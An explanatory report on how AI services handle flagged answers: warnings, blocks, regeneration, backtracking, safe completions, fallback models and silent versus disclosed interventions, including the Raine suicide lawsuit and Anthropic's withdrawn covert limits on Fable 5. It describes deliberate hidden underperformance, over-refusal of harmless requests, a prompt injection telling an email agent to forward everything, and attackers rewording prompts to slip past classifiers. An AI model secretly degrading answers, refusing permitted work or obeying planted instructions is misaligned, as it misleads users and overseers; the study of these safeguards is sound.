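The classifier's scores depend a lot on what people count as harmful. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version on three sets of English prompts. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful text that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 100.

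| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The same classifier looks good or mediocre depending on whose labels it is tested against. The team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets, but this uses the better of two modes for each set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of its rival PolyGuard.

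*FlexGuard* (2026) replaces the grades with a continuous risk score, with thresholds that developers can make stricter or looser. A service could then show low-scoring answers, warn about those in the middle and block the highest. Neither design helps when the classifier is confidently wrong. If its policy treats all medical advice as unsafe, for example, it can give ordinary advice the highest risk rating, and the service would block it.

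### A reader at risk

Showing a flagged answer with a warning is hardest to defend when the answer may endanger the reader. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in those conversations for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The count doesn't separate his messages from ChatGPT's answers.

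His parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company was able to do so and used that ability to refuse requests for copyrighted text. If so, the flags had about as much effect as they would in a system that only logs them, and any caution he saw came from the model generating the answers. Fortune (2025), summarising the allegations, reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't.

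OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. Both accounts are consistent with the classifier flagging hundreds of messages while the generator repeatedly suggested help and the conversation went on.

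*Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case among the ChatGPT product liability cases in California. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and litigation that could last years. By 1 December there were 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the stricter standards of product liability law wouldn't apply.

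Defenders of warnings can reply that their argument was about adults. OpenAI now tries to treat teenagers and adults differently. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT switches eligible accounts to a version for teenagers when it predicts the user may be under 18, whatever date of birth the user gave. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. But the coordinated suits concern adults as well as children, and an adult in a suicidal crisis may not be able to weigh a warning as the argument assumes.

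If OpenAI's count is right, more than 100 suggestions to seek help weren't enough in this case. Such messages may still work for other people, since those who take the advice and recover have no reason to sue. But the case does show the danger of treating each flagged message as a separate event. A service that attaches the same notice every time ignores that the hundredth flag in a conversation means something different from the first.

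Blocking every flagged answer would have the same blind spot. More than half of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less, so a service with a threshold above 50% would have let them through. According to his parents, the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm, despite the months of conversation before it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations, and describes work to help ChatGPT recognise them.

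Looking for signs of crisis also produces false positives. One of the comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* couldn't get dark material out of a model because it seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicidal intent. Still, losing a joke is a much smaller harm than a person in crisis might suffer. When earlier messages give real signs that the reader is in danger, the service has good reason to withhold information about a lethal dose and focus on getting them help, even if it would show others the same answer with a warning. A person who asks about paracetamol in a first message and gives no reason shows no such signs, so the notice is the only safeguard that warn-but-show can offer them.

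## The case for replacing the answer with a new one

Supporters of replacing a flagged answer think a service can often avoid the problems of both warning and blocking. A warning still lets a person in crisis read the lethal dose, and a block gives the nursing student no answer. Supporters think a different answer can often work because the user wanted help rather than one exact text. A generator can answer the same question in many ways, some of which may be both safe and useful. If the service finds one, it prevents the harm without refusing the user.

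Replacing an answer works best when the useful part can stand without the harmful part. The student asked why doctors ask when the patient took the paracetamol, and how much is lethal. A replacement that leaves out the dose can fully answer the first question but not the second.

A service can replace a flagged answer by generating new drafts until one passes, having the generator revise the answer based on a description of what was wrong, or sending the question to another model. OpenAI has also trained its generators to write safer answers from the start, so fewer need replacing.

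### Sampling until an answer passes

A generator's word choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. In the simplest kind of regeneration, the service discards the flagged draft, generates new ones and shows the first that the classifier doesn't flag.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, give a formula for why this can work even against a jailbreak. They argue that a jailbreak makes safe answers rare but seldom removes them altogether. If each draft has a probability p of being safe, the chance of getting at least one safe draft in K attempts is:

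1 − (1 − p)^K

If only one draft in five is safe, five attempts give a 67% chance of finding one.

The same formula applies to the classifier's mistakes. Suppose every draft is harmful, the classifier catches 90% of them, and its misses are independent.

| Drafts allowed | Chance that at least one harmful draft passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

A service that blocks after the first flag would show a harmful answer 10% of the time. One that uses the same classifier but allows up to ten drafts would do so 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), because the loop ends early only when the classifier misses a harmful draft.

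Real misses are correlated, since a classifier that misses one draft on a subject will probably miss similar ones. Suppose it misses 2% of drafts for half of all harmful requests and 18% for the other half. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one miss in ten drafts is 52%, compared with 65% if misses were independent. In the extreme case, the classifier misses every draft for one request in ten and catches every draft for the rest, and ten drafts are no riskier than one. Correlation makes retrying less dangerous on average, but it doesn't help against an attacker who has found a subject that the classifier can't recognise, because the first draft already gets through.

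Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, measured how often a generator gives unsafe answers across repeated drafts. A version of Meta's Llama model gave an unsafe answer in 14.4% of single drafts. When they drew ten drafts for each prompt, 66% of prompts produced at least one unsafe answer, compared with the 79% expected if the drafts were independent. The gap is modest, so assuming independence may give a reasonable rough estimate.

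A retry limit caps the risk of a harmful answer, which is 27% in the example with three drafts. But the limit also stops some searches that would have found a safe draft. If one draft in five is safe, three attempts find a safe one only 49% of the time, and the service has to block the answer the rest of the time.

Drafts that pass can also be wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests that could miss bugs. More attempts can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power is available. They then gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they treated computing as free. When the penalty for a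 faulty program was larger than the value of a correct one, the best number for some weak models was zero.

Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. The same probably applies to safety. If the classifier has flagged four drafts in a row, the request is more likely to be one for which every draft is harmful, so a pass on the fifth deserves less trust than a pass on the first.

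When the classifier flags an answer by mistake, the effect of replacing it depends on what triggered the flag. If it was one odd word, the next draft will probably pass and the user loses almost nothing. But if it was the information itself, such as a lethal dose, the classifier will keep flagging drafts that include it, and the first draft to pass will probably leave it out.

### Telling the generator what was wrong

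A service that only asks for another draft doesn't use the reason for the flag. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), who work for the company that makes the system they tested, examined whether passing the reason on improves the result. They scored 4,276 answers from four models on eight qualities, including safety, fairness and transparency. They tried three ways to repair each of the 426 answers that scored below 7 out of 10, with a limit of three tries. A language model rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original answers averaged 4.70.

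| Method | Answers that reached the pass mark | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Try again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| The same model revises, with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A safety-tuned model rewrites, with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The safety-tuned model nearly always produced a passing answer, but usefulness fell by 22.3%. Giving the original model feedback didn't reduce usefulness, and more answers passed than with blind retries, although the average final score was practically the same (6.71 against 6.72). However, 21 of the 169 answers that still failed after the original model revised them had become worse.

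Only 0.9% of all the answers failed on safety, while more than 90% failed on transparency, so the experiment was mostly about repairing faults unrelated to safety. The same scoring system guided the revisions and measured whether they had worked.

Feedback seems most useful for agents, because a harmless task often contains one harmful step. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read. Blocking the whole task stops the theft, but the user loses the summary.

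Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a checker that examines each action before the agent takes it and returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" includes a written explanation, which the agent uses to revise its plan. The checker then examines the new plan. This repeats until the checker returns "proceed" or "refuse", or until the agent runs out of attempts and stops without taking the action.

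Averaged over four agents, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74% to 10%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 28% to 69%. The benefit was smaller for an agent that already performed well. When GPT-5.1 faced instructions hidden in its tool results, successful attacks fell from 27% to 11%, but completed tasks rose only from 70% to 73%.

The quality of the feedback matters. *ToolSafe* (2026), which describes an earlier checker for agents, also reports that fuller feedback made its agents safer and more useful. Sun and colleagues found that ToolSafe mostly gave a generic hint to try something safer. In their test of hidden instructions with the model Kimi-2.5, ToolSafe let through 3% of attacks and their own system let through 8%, but the agent completed only 10% of its legitimate tasks with ToolSafe, compared with 75% with their system.

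Showing the generator the exact sentence that the classifier flagged creates a risk that blind retries don't. The generator may remove the harmful content, or it may only reword the sentence so that the classifier no longer detects it. A jailbroken generator is more likely to reword it, in which case the new draft passes but is still harmful.

### Backtracking

Regenerating a whole answer is wasteful when only a phrase is the problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of output before producing one toxic sentence. Backtracking avoids some of this waste by having the model detect the problem as it writes and go back.

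Zhang and colleagues trained models to backtrack. When its answer has become unsafe, the model produces a special marker and starts again, and the service discards everything before the marker. The training used pairs of answers, some favouring backtracking after an unsafe opening and others favouring continuing after a safe one. The method reduced Llama's rate of unsafe answers on their safety tests from 5.3% to 1.5%. A single draft from the backtracking model also did better than the safer of two drafts from the ordinary model.

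The model went back on about half of the safety test prompts, often unnecessarily, since the ordinary model answered only about one in twenty unsafely. Users would have waited an extra second on average for the first useful word. The model almost never went back on ordinary prompts.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) made the deletion more precise in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their generator outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, and the software removes only those tokens before the answer continues. If the software holds back a short stretch of a streamed answer, it can correct that text before the user sees it.

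During training, a separate model judged each answer, and the generator earned these rewards:

| What the generator did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without going back | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in the answer | −1 |

On a set of harmful requests from real chats, the share that got a harmful answer fell from 24–28% to 1–2%, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. When the researchers prevented one of the trained models from going back to delete text, its rate rose from 1% to 18%, so most of the improvement came from the deletions. With a judge that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, the rate still fell to 2–4%. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading chatbots have.

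Any system that changes answers as they are written will sometimes change one that would have been safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, offer a way to limit this. Before each token, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and the generator may not choose a token that takes this probability below a threshold c. For a prompt that the generator answers safely with probability p, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most:

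c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

If the generator answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 11% of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 affects at most 2.8%. If it answers safely only half the time, the bound at a threshold of 0.5 is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The formula also assumes that the classifier's estimates are exact. For a real classifier, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by testing it on a separate set of safe answers.

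### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to make the generator write the safer answer without prompting from a classifier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the request, then either answer it in full or refuse.

That judgement depended too much on wording. When a user asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full specifications. When the researchers reworded the request to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused, although the request was for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, said which details it was leaving out, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered a checklist of questions for the supplier.

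Safe-completion training teaches the generator to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then rewards each answer according to:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. Detailed bomb instructions might score 1 for helpfulness, but a safety score of 0 makes the reward 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. A refusal that offers useful alternatives gets a higher one, because helping with the user's ultimate goal counts as helpfulness.

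Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the method improved safety when the intent was unclear and left it about the same otherwise, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity.

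In the matched pair, safe answers to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with concrete alternatives 3. The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each answer found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated the two about equally safe.

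The method also made failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 43% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals.

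Safe-completion training should make disagreements between the generator and the classifier rarer, because the generator already leaves out what the classifier would flag. But it can't replace the classifier, because a jailbreak can defeat this training too.

### Handing the question to another model

Anthropic's Fable 5 made fallback the most prominent form of replacement. When the model launched in June 2026, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, that it happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable".

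Up to one session in twenty is a high average for a safeguard against rare misuse, and some users were affected far more than others. At launch, a biologist could lose Fable 5 for most of a day's work, while a novelist might never notice the safeguard. The figure also predates Anthropic's changes to its biology classifier.

Anthropic has not published a comparison of how users felt about fallbacks and refusals, but the claim is plausible for people with harmless requests. Someone who needs help with an ordinary laboratory protocol will usually prefer a good answer from a weaker model to no answer.

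The safety case for falling back to a weaker model depends on the harm requiring a capable one, as some misuse of biology does. That reasoning fails for the paracetamol question because almost any chatbot can give a lethal dose. A weaker model would be safer there only if it refused or left out the dose.

Anthropic's current developer guide lists five categories of flag: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other breaches of its usage policy. A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or name up to three models to try in order. Some categories have no recommended fallback model. A request for the model's internal reasoning, for example, ends in a refusal. The user also gets the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded.

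When the flag comes before any output, the fallback model answers from the beginning. When it comes partway through, the result depends on whether the app streams:

| | What happens to the partial answer |
|---|---|
| Streaming | The text already sent stays in the response, and the fallback model continues from it. |
| Not streaming | Anthropic leaves out the partial text, and the fallback model starts afresh without seeing it. |
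| No fallback set up | Anthropic tells the developer to discard the partial text. |

A streamed handover is convenient for the user, who gets one continuous answer. But any harmful text sent before the flag stays in the answer, as it does with a mid-stream block, and the fallback model receives it as context. The user may also struggle to tell which model wrote which part unless the app marks the change.

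For about an hour after a handover, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over. This sticky routing avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again, but it also lets one mistaken flag send harmless follow-up questions to the weaker model. The later answers don't carry the marker that shows a handover, because no model declined those requests. The developer's software can still check which model answered, but an app that checks only for the marker would notify the user just once.

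**Other current models.** *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also sends flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. It adds that biology questions don't fall back because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. Both the user's own words and a file or search result that the model reads can trigger a fallback. Anthropic's guide also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1, although developers who use Haiku 5.5 have to arrange the retry in their own software. The guide doesn't list Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show what happens to a flagged request on that model.

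OpenAI relies more on safe completions and on stopping the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. It also describes monitoring that can stop activity the user may not have authorised. Axios reports that a flag can slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI may ask people using ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, to review the flagged action, while a task running through the developer interface stops. Unlike an automatic replacement, a review lets the user correct a mistaken flag.

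### Is the replacement worse, and can the user tell?

A user who gets a replacement can't compare it with the original answer. In Verma and colleagues' experiment, a judge could measure the 22.3% loss of usefulness because it rated both the originals and the rewrites. Someone who read only the rewrite might have thought it was the best the service could do. A block makes it obvious that something is missing, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

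General benchmarks don't show how much a user loses through a fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a broad index of AI ability and Fable 5, with its fallbacks on, scored 60. Opus 5 now takes over from Fable 5 on flagged biology requests, and Anthropic chose it because it is weaker in biology. Despite the similar overall scores, the gap between the two models should therefore be widest on the questions that get flagged.

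*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic abandoned covert limits on the model's help with AI research within days of its launch. Telling users about the switch only partly solves the problem, because a user who knows which model answered still doesn't know which step of a protocol is wrong or missing. A beginner, who depends most on the answer, probably won't notice the flaw, though an expert may.

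Anthropic also lets people who use Fable 5 and 5.1 turn off automatic switching. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same options for Opus 5 and 5.5. The setting suits a researcher who would rather rephrase a question than rely on a weaker answer, but it doesn't help users who never find it.

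A better way to meet the objection is to have the new answer state what it leaves out, as GPT-5 did with the firework question. This is easier when the generator itself omits something than when a weaker model writes the replacement, because the weaker model may lack the information that the stronger one would have included. If the nursing student's replacement explains the timing and notes that the lethal dose is left out, she knows to look it up in her textbook. She may go into her exam believing she has the full answer if the replacement states only that paracetamol is dangerous in large amounts.

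## Whether the user should be told that a safeguard acted

A service that leaves the lethal dose out of its answer to the nursing student can tell her that it did or intervene silently. Companies that intervene silently often disclose the general policy in a blog post or technical report. The dispute is about whether to tell the user when a safeguard acts on a particular request.

### The case for silence

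A notice helps attackers as well as honest users. Suppose an attacker tries ten wordings of a forbidden request, and the service marks eight of the answers as limited. The attacker then knows which two wordings got past the safeguard and can build on them. Without the notices, the attacker would have to work out which of the ten answers were useful.

To withstand this kind of trial and error, a visible classifier must also catch rewordings and near misses. Such a classifier takes longer to build and catches more harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. A company can aim a hidden classifier more narrowly, so that it affects fewer honest users. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding a safeguard in Fable 5, in a statement that the blogger Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

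Not telling users that a safeguard acted may also be kinder to those in distress. Someone who has just described suicidal thoughts could take a notice about a safety system as an accusation and stop talking. Without a notice, the service can switch to a more careful model without interrupting the conversation.

Hiding a safeguard from attackers works only if they can't recognise a weakened answer. They can test code by running it, and they can ask a rival model the same question. Checking a laboratory protocol takes materials and perhaps weeks of work, so hiding the safeguard should protect more there. But a weakened answer that fools an attacker will also fool a scientist who has the same knowledge and whose harmless request the classifier flagged by mistake.

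### The case for notice

Users may rely on a weakened answer if they aren't told that a safeguard weakened it. An engineer, for example, might spend days of computing time on a poor design instead of checking it or using another source.

Users also can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so the company loses their reports of false positives. It can still review a sample of flagged requests, but its reviewers know less than the user does about what the request was for.

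Finally, secrecy reduces trust. Once people know that a service secretly weakens some answers, they can suspect any disappointing answer, including the great majority that no safeguard changed.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage describing a safeguard against requests for help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself but give less effective help without the user knowing, whereas the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity would visibly switch to a weaker model.

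The card named three methods. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model received it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning to change the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It wanted to stop the developers most willing to break its ban on using Claude to build competing models. The card also said, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that Anthropic expected little effect on Claude's behaviour outside frontier development.

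Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all of the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would be affected. Large AI developers probably send much more traffic than the average organisation, which would make the percentage lower.

The same figures can be used to estimate how reasonable it would be to suspect that the safeguard caused a poor answer. Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers are poor and that every weakened answer is poor. The safeguard would then account for less than 1% of poor answers across all traffic, but about 90% at an organisation where it affected 30% of requests. In both cases, users could not tell which of their poor answers it had caused.

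Critics thought this was worse than a silent block. A blocked user can at least see that there is no answer, while Fable 5 would give an answer that looked like its best effort. Goldman reported their view that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, makes this case at greater length. Lambert found the visible restrictions on biology and cybersecurity frustrating, but he accepted Anthropic's right to impose them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", and wrote that he could no longer trust it for his own work of building models. He also worried that the practice might lead, for example, to a model that silently manipulates a workplace whose use of AI it considers unsafe, though he said Anthropic had not done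 this. He asked why the company didn't use a classifier to downgrade these requests openly.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the model would become worse at the AI part of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Telling users about the safeguard doesn't answer either objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, accepted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if partly competitive, but called hiding it a serious mistake.

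Deliberately weakening a model can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Anthropic reversed its decision within about a day of the launch. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason for the refusal shown in the developer interface. Lambert had asked for essentially this. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

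The warning is plausible, given Anthropic's argument that visible safeguards have to be broader, but it is hard to check. The revised system card describes the new classifiers as narrow too, but gives no traffic estimate to compare with the 0.03%. It says that Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Complaints are a poor measure of the classifier's accuracy, because users could see its mistakes after the change and would complain more even if it made no more of them. There was also little time to compare the two versions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic suspended the model for all customers on 12 June to comply with a US government order.

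### ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations

OpenAI had a similar dispute in autumn 2025, although it had announced its plan in advance. On 2 September, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models as part of a 120-day programme to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

The announcement didn't prepare users for the model switching they noticed later that month. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, written by the user lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September, when a post on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said that it switched models temporarily, for single messages,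 and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Subscribers objected that they were paying for a particular model and couldn't turn the router off. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". Others said OpenAI was treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. The Decoder pointed out that the September announcement used the phrase "acute distress", while Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional topic.

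The protest led to an explanation, but Turley's statement included no promise to notify users of each switch or let them opt out. ChatGPT now lets users retry a flagged prompt on a less capable model, which is closer to the control the subscribers wanted.

OpenAI's router is easier to defend than Fable 5's hidden limits because OpenAI chose the replacement model to handle the subject with more care, and users could find out which model had answered if they asked. But they would think to ask only if they suspected a switch. A person in distress is unlikely to suspect one, and if they are used to a particular model's manner, they may notice only that the chatbot has become colder.

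### What happens when platforms explain removals

Social media companies have hidden and removed posts for years, so researchers could measure how people respond. Social media is an imperfect comparison for chatbots because the moderated person wrote the content, whereas a chatbot user only asked for it. For a chatbot user, the nearest equivalent to posting another forbidden comment is making another forbidden request.

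People often don't understand why a platform has acted. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% didn't understand the reason, 29% expressed some frustration and only 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

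Explanations are also associated with better behaviour later. Jhaver and two other researchers analysed 32 million Reddit posts in a study whose abstract appears in the forum discussion *Transparency in moderation really matters*. When moderators explained a removal, the odds of future removals were lower, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes a study of about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts in which users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines.

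These studies observed what moderators chose to do. Moderators may explain themselves more often to people who seem likely to listen, and those people might have improved anyway.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and sent the commenter a warning. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in what the commenters do next is probably due to Facebook's response.

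Deleting a first-time offender's comment with a warning reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12 per user, about half the average of 0.23 among users just below the deletion threshold. The warned users also posted less at first. After 28 days, the drop in rule-breaking was still statistically significant, but the drop in posting was not. Hiding comments had no significant effect on rule-breaking or posting.

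This fits the case for telling users, since the commenters who changed their behaviour were the ones Facebook had warned. But deletion is also a harsher penalty than hiding, and it applied to comments with higher scores, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the warning.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. One filter reduced views of offensive comments by 12%, and a later one reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither significantly changed how often people visited or how much they posted, offensive content included. Grüning and Katsaros assigned the filter to viewers at random, so the trials don't test what happens when a platform tells authors that it filtered their content. In the first trial, viewers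 could see the filter and switch to all comments, but they switched in under 1% of the cases in which the option appeared.

A fall in later removals is good news only if people have stopped breaking the rules, but they may instead have learned to word forbidden posts so that moderators miss them. Zhou, Young and colleagues note in *Who, Why, and How* (2026) that earlier research leaves unclear which of these happens. This is the central question for AI services, because people who oppose telling users that a safeguard acted expect attackers to use the notices to learn how to evade it.

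Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They counted a user as compliant if the user kept posting without an unusually high rate of further removals. Users complied most often after messages from bots, although bots may handle simpler cases. Longer explanations reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire for serious violations. That result is tentative, since only 33 of the 480 interactions they tested between wording and context remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The study compares kinds of notice but can't show whether notice works better than silence, because all of these users received a message.

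An explanation can also affect people who only witness it. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) used data on 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities to match users who had commented in a thread containing a public explanation with similar users who hadn't. The bystanders later posted more, but the quality of their posts didn't improve significantly. Chatbot conversations are private, so a notice to one user has no bystanders unless the user publishes it.

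### Shadow banning

The closest parallel to a hidden AI safeguard is shadow banning, in which a platform shows a person's posts to fewer people without telling the poster. As with a weakened answer, everything looks normal to the person affected.

People who aren't told look for evidence themselves. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey on how users had concluded that a platform was shadow banning them. The most common method was noticing a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account whether their posts were visible (42%). A drop in engagement is weak evidence, since the post may just be uninteresting. But users can't easily disprove a shadow ban either, so people who were never shadow banned can keep believing they were.

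Checking from a second account is a better test, and researchers have automated similar checks. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) describes tests of whether Twitter had reduced a profile's visibility, for example by leaving it out of search results even when someone searched for the exact username. The tests didn't wrongly identify normal users as banned, but they could miss forms of banning that nobody knew how to detect, so their count of banned profiles was a minimum. An attacker could test a chatbot in the same way, by using several accounts to ask it questions with known answers. A determined attacker is more likely to do this than an ordinary user, so hiding a safeguard's action may mislead ordinary users more than attackers.

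Denials can make the loss of trust worse. Twitter at first denied shadow banning, but *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) reports that the platform, by then called X, began to acknowledge such practices in its terms of service in 2024. Anthropic did disclose its hidden limits at launch, but in a document that few users would read.

Telling the user only that a safeguard acted may not restore much trust. Moderation practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) widely agreed that successful moderation is transparent. One criticised TikTok for telling users only that a post had broken its guidelines, without naming the rule or explaining what happens after an appeal. If the nursing student didn't know which rule the AI's answer had triggered, she would struggle to argue that the flag was a mistake.

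### How to test the two positions

Anthropic's reversal can't settle the dispute, because the company changed the notice, the classifier and the response at the same time. A better test would change only the notice. Researchers could recruit red-teamers trying to get forbidden answers and professionals with legitimate work in the same field, then randomly assign each person to a version of the service that announces its interventions or one that doesn't. They would have to assign each person rather than each request, because someone who saw notices on half of their requests could apply what they learned to the rest.

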